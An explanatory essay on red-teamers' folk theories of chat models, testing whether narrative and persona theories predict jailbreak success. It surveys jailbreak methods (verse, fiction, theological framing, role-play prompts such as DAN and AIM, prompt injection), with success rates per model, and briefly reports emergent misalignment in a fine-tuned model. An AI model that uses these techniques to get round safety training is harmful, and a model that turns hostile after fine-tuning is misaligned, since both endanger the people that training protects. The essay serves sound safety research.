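# How well red-teamers' folk theories of language models predict which attacks succeed

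## What red-teamers do and what they believe about the models they attack

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out how it fails, usually so that its developer can fix the faults. The phrase comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security borrowed it before AI developers did. Breaking into a computer system used to take technical skill, but anyone who can write can try to break a chat model, because it takes instructions in ordinary language. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began posting screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit.

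Skilled red-teamers chose their attacks based on ideas about how the model behaves. Some thought of it as continuing whatever story it was in. Others thought of it as an actor who adopts the morals of its role, or as a literal-minded person whom a good talker could persuade. Attackers use explanations like these to decide what to try next, and the explanations have since spread to research papers and guides to good practice. Whether someone who holds one can predict which attacks will succeed is a separate question.

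### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages, which *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it). The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because people also write lists of questions.

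Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into something like an assistant by training it further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually comes next. Human raters say which responses they prefer, a reward signal derived from those preferences scores new responses, and training pushes the model toward high scores. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

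Lin stresses that the later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter. A model that declines to explain something may therefore still have the explanation encoded in its weights, which is why jailbreaks have something to extract. Many products do add separate programs that filter what goes into the model or comes out of it. The product also draws each response at random from probabilities the model returns, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one draw and full compliance on the next.

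Researchers usually report an attack's strength as an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as a success. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, followed a common procedure. They ran 22,500 attacks against five models with downloadable weights, which left 20,812 usable responses, and had the model Gemini 3.8 Flash score each response on a ten-point scale. They counted a score of 6 or more as a success, so that

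ASR = (responses scored 6 or higher) ÷ (all responses scored).

The rate ranged from 12.5 to 22.7 percent across the kinds of harm and levels of detail they compared. A stricter or laxer judge would have changed those figures even with the same models. So would a different attempt budget, which is the number of responses an attacker may draw for one request before the request counts as a failure.

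### Folk theories, from news feeds to chatbots

Researchers who study how people use software took the term "folk theory" from cognitive science and first used it heavily in work on social media feeds. Facebook does not tell its users how it chooses the posts they see, and Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, noted that many did not know an algorithm was choosing them. For a follow-up, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users while showing them alternative versions of their own feeds, and collected ten folk theories of how the feed worked, some of them unexpected. Users who got a few visible hints about the algorithm quickly came up with theories and then made plans based on them.

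Folk theories are usually defined as the intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain what a technological system does and what follows from it. This definition comes from *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017), a study of Twitter users. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) adds that people consider a folk theory good enough if it helps them reach a goal, whether or not anyone could show it to be correct. Drawing on experiments in cognitive science, the paper also describes folk theories as fragmentary and not necessarily consistent, so one person can hold several at once. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) describes users who had to keep re-evaluating their theories because the platforms kept changing.

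Lin uses "folk" to describe a kind of explanation, regardless of how sophisticated the speaker is, and points out that both researchers and lay users hold informal accounts alongside technical ones. On his account, a folk theory of language models typically takes one real feature, such as next-token prediction, and treats it as an explanation of the whole system. Ordinary users mix their explanations freely. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behavior, people attributed human-like reasoning to a system they knew was statistical.

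Like the Facebook users, red-teamers pursue a goal through an opaque system that its owner keeps revising, and they learn about the system from its outputs. But red-teamers can try an attack and see the result in seconds, as often as they like, which in principle makes their folk theories far easier to test than the users'.

### What 28 attackers said they were doing

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023; revised version in PLOS ONE, January 2025) is the fullest record of what red-teamers believe. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT came out. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, asked each one who else had an interesting view (snowball sampling), and stopped when new interviews added little to their categories. The group included research scientists, software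 engineers, an artist, a game designer and someone who ran inventory at a weed farm. Employers included Microsoft and Google. The sample is heavily male. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to talk. A later survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found a milder skew, with women making up 26 percent of those who had jailbroken a chatbot and 42 percent of the whole sample.

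The interviewers did not explain the aims of the study until the end. From the second interview on, they prioritized asking people to share their screens and attack a model live, because concrete examples led to better discussion than general descriptions. The recordings totaled 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour each. Software transcribed them, and the researchers tagged the text by hand. Two authors annotated the first three interviews together, then invited one of the interviewees to become a third annotator. The three split ten more interviews and annotated two more jointly to check that they agreed, and the first author annotated the remaining thirteen. This produced 265 different tags on more than 2,000 passages. The researchers grouped the tags into 16 categories, plus a set that fit none of them, and based their account on these groups.

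The activity had no settled name at the time. Six interviewees called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. Inie and colleagues later chose "red teaming" and defined it by five traits: people look for limits, mean no harm, work by hand, share their finds as a loose team, and have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset.

The researchers drew up a taxonomy of five categories, 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the passages about method. They named the categories and strategies themselves and mostly kept the interviewees' own names for the techniques.

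| Category | Strategies | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode; prompt injection; stylizing | Changes the form of the request, for instance by putting it into program code, an encoding or a formal register, or imitates the developer's own instructions |
| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | Uses moves that work on people, such as distraction or asking for slightly more each time |
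| Possible worlds | Emulations; world building | Describes a setting with different rules, from an imaginary computer to an emergency in which the forbidden act is the right one |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; roleplaying | Borrows a familiar form or character: a poem, a game, a forum post, a persona |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | Draws the response again, starts a fresh session, raises the randomness, or asks the model itself for ideas |

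Several interviewees described the beliefs about the model that lay behind these strategies. One recounted an attack in which the user wrote into the text that the character screening the prompts had died. His explanation matches the narrative theory. To a language model, he said, the security check was "nothing more than a narrative that it continued." Others gave the model a persona to get that persona's moral code. An interviewee who favored distraction thought that a shift of context tied the situation to "this other set of priorities," which comes close to the theory of competing objectives. Another expected attackers to give up English for precise machine-like instructions that would confuse models in ways nobody could foresee. Mismatched generalization is the technical version of that hunch. One interviewee used the persuasion theory as a working rule, saying "you are writing directions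 for a human being," and specified a diligent person with perhaps a high school education who may not ask questions.

Inie and colleagues also collected the metaphors these red-teamers used, as evidence of how they made sense of the model. *What's the Folk Theory?* (French and Hancock, 2017) had already drawn folk theories of Facebook and Twitter feeds from the metaphors of 3,375 people. The red-teamers most often described the model as a fortress, and spoke of getting around walls, bypassing a guard or finding back doors. The second most common metaphor was an object in space, which one can push in a direction or back into a corner. Less often, they described the model as a vehicle to steer or derail, a landscape, a material to bend, a deity to invoke, a captive or a cake.

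If Lin is right, the fortress metaphor describes safety training poorly, because training doesn't build a wall around an untouched interior. The metaphor better fits a product with separate filters. The cake metaphor is closer to how the weights change. One interviewee started to describe an ethics layer that the developers had put on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had "baked" it in. Red-teamers who imagine a wall look for the one gap that opens everything, while those who think of the model as an object to push expect to get a little further with each message.

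A number of interviewees declined to explain anything, which is the alchemist mindset. One said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete." Another liked to call prompts spells and models demons, and described the method as "throwing stuff at a wall, seeing what sticks." He thought the magic talk kept him honest by reminding him that he did not understand what he was playing with. He also rejected the idea of a toolbox, because people know what their tools do. Inie told the psychology news site PsyPost that the more senior the interviewees were, the more likely they were to describe the work in arcane terms (Dolan, 2025, *LLM red teamers*). The alchemists' refusal to theorize anticipates the view that many attempts matter more than any theory.

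One interviewee was less modest about prediction and said his intuition let him "make snap judgments about what techniques will work." Hardly anyone could check such a claim, because most kept no structured record of their prompts or the responses, though many thought they should. The community's knowledge came from screenshots. Red-teamers spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on a typical attack and stopped when the output was good enough.

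Inie and colleagues set out to discover and map what practitioners do and think, not to verify hypotheses, and they mostly decline to say how many interviewees held a given view. They call the findings a snapshot, since many of the techniques had stopped working on the popular models by the time the paper appeared. They leave testing to future work, so the study is good evidence that red-teamers held these theories, but it provides no evidence about whether the theories are true.

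### Beliefs since then

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses the taxonomy from Inie and colleagues to summarize best practices for attacking models. But the interviews behind the taxonomy covered only which strategies people used and how they explained them. They didn't measure how often any strategy worked, so they can't show which practices are best. Inie and colleagues treat the overlap between their categories and those in later taxonomies as confirmation of their findings. The overlap confirms that people attack models in these ways, but not that the attacks work.

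It is less clear why people converge on the same strategies. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) watched 92 participants try to jailbreak models and found that novices came up on their own with strategies much like the known ones, such as disguising the purpose of a request. The novices may have discovered something real about models, or they may have used the moves that anyone makes after being refused, having practiced them on other people since childhood. Agreement among attackers is consistent with both explanations. Participants who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more, which suggests that there is something to know, but it could as easily be a stock of working examples as a correct theory.

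The data contradict at least one common belief, that a jailbreak must be more elaborate than an ordinary conversation. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared real jailbreak conversations with ordinary ones on a broad set of complexity measures and found no significant difference. The data cover what users actually write, so much more elaborate attacks may still exist in laboratories.

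A newer group of practitioners seems to theorize less about the model. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them described red teaming as a search through a space of possible prompts too large to cover, and judged their work by attack success rate, coverage and the variety of what they found. The other two, who came from language processing, saw it as detecting bad content. The search view resembles the alchemists' attitude in that it needs no account of why a prompt works. However, all the interviewees had a background in computer science and fifteen were doctoral students, so the contrast with 2022 may reflect who was interviewed more than a change in the field's views. They were also unsure what counted as a successful attack, since some models refused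 and then answered anyway in the same response, and others gave invented bomb instructions.

Automated red-teaming also depends on people's assumptions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that a person still writes the instructions that an attacking model follows. They then kept the attacking model the same and varied only the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent of the time when they didn't. The examples were tied to particular instruction templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of the gap.

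Rival explanations of why jailbreaks work still coexist. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) summarizes jailbreaking research by presenting the persuasion account directly before the accounts based on conflicting aims and on gaps in safety training, without choosing between them. There may be no need to choose if each is true of some attacks, but finding out requires tests that the theories could fail.

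### Five tests of a theory

By DeVito's standard, a folk theory is good enough if it helps an attacker work productively. Predicting which attacks succeed is a stricter standard, and there are five ways to check whether a theory meets it.

The ranking test checks whether a theory can predict, before anyone runs the attacks, how kinds of attack will rank by success rate. If a theory correctly identifies what makes attacks work, attacks with more of it should succeed more often. The comparison is fair only when every kind of attack is tried on the same target model with the same harmful requests, judge and attempt budget. Even then, a theory can get the order right by luck, because kinds of attack differ in many ways at once; story prompts, for example, are also long.

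An ablation tests whether an attack works for the reason a theory gives. The experimenter removes or reverses only the part of the attack that the theory names and keeps everything else the same, including the length if possible. Suppose an attack wraps a request in a story and succeeds 40 percent of the time. If replacing the story with unrelated text of the same length lowers the rate to 10 percent, the story was responsible for most of the attack's success. If the rate stays near 40 percent, the story made little difference, even if the explanation sounded natural.

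A theory of why attacks work should also help people design new attacks that succeed. This new-attack test needs a control group but seldom has one. An attacker who writes 500 prompts from a theory will probably find a few that work, but so might an attacker who writes 500 varied prompts without one. The theory's contribution is the difference in how many of their prompts succeed. Of the five tests, this one comes closest to what practitioners themselves want from a theory.

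To pass the model test, a theory must predict which models a given attack will work on. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks that people share online and found that those from the chat platform Discord worked 3.9 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude models and 1.6 percent of the time on OpenAI's. The paper suggests that a conversational platform encourages psychological strategies that Claude models are especially vulnerable to. That may be right, but the explanation came after the results. Passing the model test would require naming the vulnerable models before running the attacks, based on what is known about their size or training.

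The last test is whether the theory predicts how an attack's success changes as models improve. A theory that traces the weakness to an ability, such as skill at following a story, implies that the weakness could grow with the ability unless safety training keeps up. If the weakness comes from a gap in the training data, it should shrink as developers fill the gap. One of Inie's interviewees made a forecast of this kind, which is useful because it could have turned out wrong. He expected attacks that rely on real ambiguity about what is appropriate to keep working longer than attacks that bluntly tell the model to ignore its instructions.

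Explaining a known success is much easier than passing any of these tests. A prompt famous in 2023 asked ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who used to tell bedtime stories about her job in a napalm factory. Inie and colleagues classify it as distraction, but it fits equally well as roleplaying, because the model gets a character, or as fiction, because it involves a bedtime story. It could also be explained as persuasion, because the user poses as a bereaved grandchild. Since all four theories can explain why the prompt worked, its success isn't evidence for one over the others.

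By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds of theory A over theory B by P(result | A) ÷ P(result | B). If both theories lead us to expect the grandmother prompt to work, this ratio is close to 1 and the prompt's success barely changes the odds. Suppose instead that removing the story has a 90 percent chance of weakening the attack under the narrative theory and a 30 percent chance under a rival theory. If the attack weakens, the odds shift threefold toward the narrative theory. If it doesn't, they shift sevenfold toward the rival (10 percent against 70). These figures are invented, but in general a result supports a theory to the extent that the theory made it more probable than its rivals did.

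Another weakness of after-the-fact explanations is that they can fit different results. Feffer and colleagues found that short and long instructions to the attacking model produced higher success rates (18.0 and 19.2 percent) than medium ones (14.9 percent). They present as an interpretation that short instructions leave the attacker free, long ones supply useful context, and medium ones constrain the attacker without helping enough. If medium instructions had produced the highest success rate, it would have been just as easy to say that they strike the right balance.

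Red-teamers base their theories on a biased sample of attacks. People post the jailbreaks that worked and mostly don't record the failures that would have counted against a theory. Developers also keep patching their models, so an attacker whose prompt stops working can always blame the patch rather than the theory.

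## The narrative theory: the model continues whatever story it is in

Of the red-teamers' folk theories, the narrative theory is closest to how developers build a model. A pretrained model continues text, which can include rules. According to the theory, a rule is just one more element of the text, like a character or a setting, and it affects the response only by making some continuations more likely than others. An attacker can therefore make the rule irrelevant by changing the rest of the text, without contradicting the rule. One interviewee gave this explanation for the attack in which the person screening the prompts dies: once the story has no censor, it no longer leads to a refusal.

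A model produces a response one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

P(response | text so far) = P(token 1 | text so far) × P(token 2 | text so far, token 1) × …

The "text so far" includes the developer's rule, the attacker's story and the request, and the formula does not distinguish the rule from the rest. The model also adds each new token to this text, so a response that begins inside the story will probably stay there. A red-teamer interviewed by Inie and colleagues had noticed this while writing stories with a model. Once the model introduced werewolves, he could not get back to his plot: "You just have to undo until there are no more werewolves."

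Safety training makes refusals likely, so one could object that a chat model no longer simply continues text. A defender of the theory can reply that safety training works by changing the probabilities of what text comes next. It makes a refusal the likely continuation when a user asks an assistant for something harmful, but it may have done little to make one likely in a folktale or a forum thread, where a refusal would be out of place.

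Some interviewees kept the story the model was already in but changed where it was heading, which Inie and colleagues call re-storying. Others built a world with different rules, such as a Roman gladiator fight, where talk of killing opponents is normal, or an imaginary computer on which any fault disappears when the user says it has. A third group switched genres. One man got instructions for raising the dead by asking for a poem, though a model might answer that request simply because it is harmless fantasy. Another asked for a forum post and then for increasingly unpleasant versions of it.

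The interviewees were using two versions of the theory, since a forum post isn't fiction. In the narrow version, the model is less likely to refuse because the events are imaginary. In the broad version, the model produces whatever usually appears in the prompt's genre, fictional or not. The broad version is harder to refute because almost any prompt belongs to some genre.

### What the theory predicts

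If the narrow version is right, a request framed as fiction should succeed more often than the same request made plainly. A scene with characters and something at stake should also work better than a single line announcing that what follows is a story, because the scene gives the model more to continue.

The narrative theory's most useful prediction is that shuffling the sentences of a successful story prompt should weaken the attack. Shuffling keeps the words, the length and the fictional label the same but leaves no story for the model to continue. A rival theory, that attacks work because their text is unusual, predicts no such loss, since the shuffled text is stranger than the original.

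The theory also implies that more capable models should be easier to attack with stories, other things being equal.

### Poetry as a test case

Poetry makes a good test because attackers used it from the start and researchers have since tried it at scale. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) compared 30 attack methods, including one that used a poem. The poem attack succeeded on 4 of 32 harmful requests (12 percent) on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The plain requests succeeded once on GPT-4 (3 percent) and never on Claude v1.3, a difference small enough to be chance.

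The same experiment included a non-fictional frame, a request for an encyclopedia article. This succeeded 38 percent of the time on GPT-4, three times as often as the poem, and a variant with a title succeeded 50 percent of the time. Both requests failed every time on Claude. The GPT-4 result counts against the narrow version of the theory, because the factual genre did better than the literary one. The broad version fits this result but would also fit the opposite one.

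Two years later, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They began with 20 poems they had written in English and Italian, each a short scene that ended with an explicit instruction. These succeeded 62 percent of the time. The paper gives no success rate for prose versions of the same 20 requests, so the figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

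In the second part of the study, the researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from a benchmark published by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one as a poem, using five of the handmade poems as style examples. They sent each poem and, as a control, each original prompt to every model once, producing about 60,000 responses. The success rate rose from 8.08 percent for the originals to 43.07 percent for the poems.

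| Model | Original prompts (%) | Same prompts in verse (%) | 20 handmade poems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.81 | 76.71 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15 | 66.73 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.93 | 55.44 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.14 | 43.44 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.10 | 6.14 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.01 | 5.45 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27 | 0.60 | 10 |
| All 25 models | 8.08 | 43.07 | 62 |

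Three models judged each response, which counted as unsafe if at least two of them labeled it unsafe. Five people also labeled a sample of 600 responses, and the researchers report strong agreement with the judges. The definition of "unsafe" was broad. It covered instructions and technical details but also any "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request", which could include a willing reply with no useful information. The judges applied the same definition to prose and verse, so it can't account for the whole gap, but it would widen the gap if poems draw more of these willing but useless replies. All three judges were also among the 25 targets, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the poems.

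Even with these reservations, the rise is far too large to be chance, and it confirms that changing the form of a request can change the outcome. The differences between models are harder to explain with the narrative theory. Every model in the table learned to continue text, yet the rate rose by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and by 3 for Anthropic's. Who trained a model is a far better predictor here than the fact that it continues stories. On Claude Haiku 4.5, verse did worse than prose, so "universal" in the paper's title is too strong.

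Skill at interpreting text doesn't predict the pattern well either. Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models in the GPT-5 and Claude families refused more often, and suggest that these models may fail to decode the metaphors. But in their results for the 1,200 poems, the smaller model did worse in several other families. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models gave unsafe responses to 23 percent of the poems, compared with 9 percent for the larger. Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than the larger Qwen3-Max, and the three Gemini models were within two percentage points of one another.

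The same group, Icaro Lab in Rome, repeated the comparison on one more model, Qwen3-14B. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) found that the model gave unsafe responses to 10.44 percent of the benchmark prompts when they were written in prose and 46.92 percent when they were written in verse, close to the earlier averages.

They also ran a smaller set of 20 matched pairs, each a poem and a prose version, and labeled the responses by hand. The poems succeeded seven times and the prose versions six. The pairs cover the same four areas of risk as the 20 handmade poems. If they use the same poems, this is the prose control that the first paper lacked, and verse added almost nothing on this model, though 20 pairs can't rule out a moderate effect. The prose versions succeeded at three times the rate of the benchmark's prose prompts, which suggests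 that the choice and wording of the requests matter a great deal even without verse.

### Fiction or unusual text?

A poem can differ from a plain request by being fictional, by being unusual text, or by leaving out the words that usually go with a harmful request. Bisconti and colleagues favor the unusual text as an explanation, arguing that safety training concentrates on ordinary prose and fails to carry over to other styles. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) explains their results the same way. This explanation, called mismatched generalization, is a rival to the narrative theory. The poems give it some support because they contain very little story. The harmless sample that the researchers printed is a description of a baker guarding an oven, followed by a request for the method of making a cake. It has a scene and a metaphor but no events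 for a model to continue.

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested which features of a poem make it succeed as an attack. In 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts, they removed one device at a time, such as rhyme, meter or imagery, from the poems or added it to the prose. On average, one such change switched the response between safe and unsafe in about 16 percent of cases. Removing rhyme led to refusals for five of 30 successful poems, while adding rhyme to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe responses.

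In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced explicit words with milder synonyms to make the prose rhyme, and they concluded that the new words had caused the change. They then moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This was the only vocabulary change they tried that consistently changed the verdicts. In one worked example, they also added and removed purely figurative passages, and the response stayed unsafe throughout. That is one example on one model, but it goes against the prediction that a more absorbing frame should do better.

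The paper also prints the instruction given to DeepSeek-R1, which was to turn each benchmark prompt into a poem that masked the original request but still drew out practical guidance. The rise from 10 to 47 percent therefore measures the combined effect of verse and deliberate disguise. The 2025 paper says its own instruction forbade any optimization of the harmful content. But both studies used the same model to rewrite the same benchmark, so the 2025 result may have the same problem.

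Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that varies story and verse separately. For each harmful request, the experimenter would write four versions of the same length with the same explicit terms: a story in prose, a story in verse, a factual text in prose, and a factual text in verse. A fifth version would be the prose story with its sentences shuffled.

| Version of the request | Success rate if fiction does the work | Success rate if unusual text does the work |
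|---|---|---|
| Story in ordinary prose | High | Low |
| Story in verse | High | High |
| Factual text in ordinary prose | Low | Low |
| Factual text in verse | Low | High |
| Prose story with sentences shuffled | Low | High |

From the first four versions, one can calculate two effects:

story effect = (average ASR of the two stories) − (average ASR of the two factual texts)

verse effect = (average ASR of the two verse texts) − (average ASR of the two prose texts)

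The narrow narrative theory predicts a large story effect, and the unusual-text explanation predicts a large verse effect. If both effects are small when the explicit words stay and grow when milder words replace them, vocabulary was responsible. The poetry studies compared only plain prose with figurative verse, so their main result can't separate the three explanations.

### Fictional and non-fictional versions of the same requests

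Longer stories may be a fairer test of the theory than poems. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories, each containing a harmful procedure. They asked 26 models to analyze the plots using the scheme of Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who broke Russian folktales down into standard events. The average success rate was 71.3 percent, and the stories worked on some models that had resisted the handmade poems. GPT-5's rate rose from 10 percent with the poems to 43 percent with the stories, and GPT-5 Nano's rose from 0 to 38 percent.

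This appears to fit the prediction that a fuller story works better than a thin one, but the tales differ from the poems in other ways too. They come with an analytical task, which the researchers think accounts for much of the effect because it presents the harmful content as something to interpret. The stories also already contain the beginnings of the procedure, so part of an "unsafe" response may repeat what the attacker supplied. Bisconti and colleagues predicted that the tales would succeed more often than both direct requests and ordinary fictional prose with the same meaning. That comparison would have separated the effect of the task from that of the story, but they report no results for either control. It is also unclear which prompts the 71.3 percent average covers, since some of the tables that give it as the overall figure are labeled as covering only the ten most successful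 prompts.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same lab, comes closer to comparing fiction with non-fiction. The researchers rewrote the MLCommons requests in five ways and tried them on 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One was the cyberpunk tale with its plot analysis. The others were a theological debate, a stream-of-consciousness memoir, a bureaucratic document to translate and a fragmented text to interpret. The plain requests succeeded 3.84 percent of the time and the rewritten ones 55.14 percent.

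The theological debate did best, at 64.68 percent, so the cyberpunk tale can't have done better. The memoir did worst, at 36.83 percent, even though it is a narrative and the debate isn't. If fiction or storytelling were the main cause, the order should have been different. The broad version of the theory can explain the result by treating theological argument as a genre in which full answers are normal. But it gave no reason beforehand to rank theology above memoir, and a useful theory should predict a 28-point difference.

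The frames are hard to compare because each came with its own task. The memoir required a psychological analysis of its narrator and the debate required a resolution, so the tasks may have produced the ranking. The judges also had instructions to mark doubtful responses unsafe, which probably raised the figures for frames that draw ambiguous answers.

The benchmark shows that attacks based on form still worked on models released in 2026, although it did not include verse. As with the poems, success rates varied widely by provider. The rewritten requests succeeded 73.2 percent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30.2 percent on GPT-5.4 and 15.6 percent on Claude Opus 4.6.

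### A forecast from the first interviews

One interviewee expected attacks based on real ambiguity to outlast blunt orders to ignore instructions, which had partly happened already. He had heard that classic prompt injection, in which the attacker's text overrides the developer's, did not seem to work at all on Anthropic's model, and he guessed that it had been useful only from early to late 2022. Another interviewee expected the opposite, calling prompt injection "currently unfixable" because a developer had no way to tell the model which parts of the text to distrust. His pessimism makes sense if the narrative theory is right and all text has equal standing.

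The part of the forecast about ambiguity has held up well so far. A poem or a request for literary analysis leaves some doubt about what the user wants, and such attacks were still succeeding more than three years after the interviews.

Results on newer models fit the theory less well. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models agreed. One group of attacks applied six fixed templates to every request, including role play, encyclopedia articles and several encodings. In 46,956 attempts on each model, the templates succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 (0.17 percent) and 17 times on Fable 5 (0.04 percent). Even if all of those successes had come from the encyclopedia template, its success rate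 would have been about 1 percent on Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent on Fable 5.

An encyclopedia article is an ambiguous setting for a harmful request, so ambiguity alone wasn't enough to keep these attacks working. Attacks in which another model wrote new wording for each request did better. A single persuasive rewrite succeeded 3.00 percent of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.42 percent on Fable 5. Repeated revision in response to the target's answers raised these rates to 8.52 and 5.02 percent. Fresh wording may matter more to whether an attack keeps working than the distinction the interviewee drew. Franco's list has no attack that orders the model to ignore its instructions, so we can't tell from it which of the two kinds lasts longer.

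An attack's success rate can rise from one model to the next. The single persuasive rewrite succeeded 7.63 percent of the time on Fable 5.1, a higher rate than on its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, which may explain part of the increase.

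## The persona theory: the model plays a character, and the character decides what it will do

Some red-teamers think the characters in a story matter more than the plot. According to the persona theory, a chat model normally plays a helpful assistant, and it refuses harmful requests because such an assistant would refuse them. If an attacker gets the model to play someone else, its responses follow that character's morals instead. The attacker's task is then to think of someone who would happily answer the question and to ask the model to play that person.

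### The case for the theory

Probably the best-known early jailbreak was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a long prompt that had ChatGPT play a cheerful rebel who ignored OpenAI's rules. It worked until OpenAI patched it. Writers on AI safety forums already had an explanation. Simulator theory, which took shape there in 2022, separates the model from the characters in its text, much as the laws of physics are separate from the people who obey them. The characters have morals and aims, the model has none of its own, and the prompt determines which characters are likely to appear. As a formula:

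P(response | prompt) = sum over characters c of P(c | prompt) × P(response | prompt, c)

An attack works by raising P(c | prompt) for characters who would comply.

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, added the claim that training a chatbot to have some trait makes it easier to bring out a character with the exact opposite trait. The effect is named after the wicked counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. Nardo's first reason is that texts that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it. The second is that once a character has been described, describing its opposite takes very little more information, because one only has to turn polite into rude and honest into deceitful. The third is that fiction tends to give a hero an antagonist. Nardo calls DAN the perfect opposite of the assistant OpenAI had trained, and LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect*, a community reference page,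 classes most chatbot jailbreaks as examples of the effect.

Nardo therefore advises attackers to address the chatbot as if it were already a secret rebel, instead of tricking a well-behaved character. Nardo wrote a jailbreak this way and took its success as good evidence for simulator theory. The evidence is weak because Nardo didn't compare the jailbreak with prompts written without the theory.

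Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the bad character in charge. A rude reply rules out the polite character, but a polite reply doesn't rule out a rebel who is pretending. Readers objected with a small calculation. Suppose the good character is always polite, the bad one is polite half the time, and both start out equally likely. After n polite replies in a row,

P(bad character | n polite replies) = 1 ÷ (2ⁿ + 1)

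This probability falls toward zero, and the chance that a rude reply ever comes is 50 percent. Others replied that a model can use only a limited stretch of text. If that stretch holds ten replies, the probability never drops below 1 in 1,025, and a rude reply will eventually come. Nardo conceded in the discussion that the change to the bad character isn't inevitable.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the most careful version of the theory. They work at Anthropic and claim no originality for the general idea. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant, who speaks in the chatbot's turns. Each training example raises the probability of the kinds of Assistant who would give that response. Training leaves a range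 of possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation narrows further. *The Persona Selection Model* applies this to attacks that fill a prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and treats those examples as overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything.

The best support Marks and colleagues cite comes from experiments on training. Researchers found that a model they had fine-tuned (trained further) to write insecure code also began to express wishes to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. When they changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly, the wider change didn't appear, even though the code was essentially the same. The persona theory explains the difference well, because someone who plants security flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is only following instructions. This comparison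 is close to an ablation, and a theory on which the model learns only from the code would have trouble explaining the result. But attackers of chat models can usually change only the prompt, so the theory also has to work for prompts.

### Role play against three models in 2023

Wei and colleagues included four popular prompts from the prompt-sharing site Jailbreak Chat in their 2023 comparison of attacks, choosing them by users' votes and the site's own score. They describe all four as role play combined with detailed instructions. They also tried one of them, Evil Confidant, as a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

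| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude v1.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97 | 75 | 0 |
| Developer mode | 78 | 53 | 0 |
| Developer mode, with a rant about the rules | 97 | 50 | 9 |
| Evil Confidant, in the user's message | – | 0 | 0 |
| Evil Confidant, as the system prompt | 88 | 53 | – |

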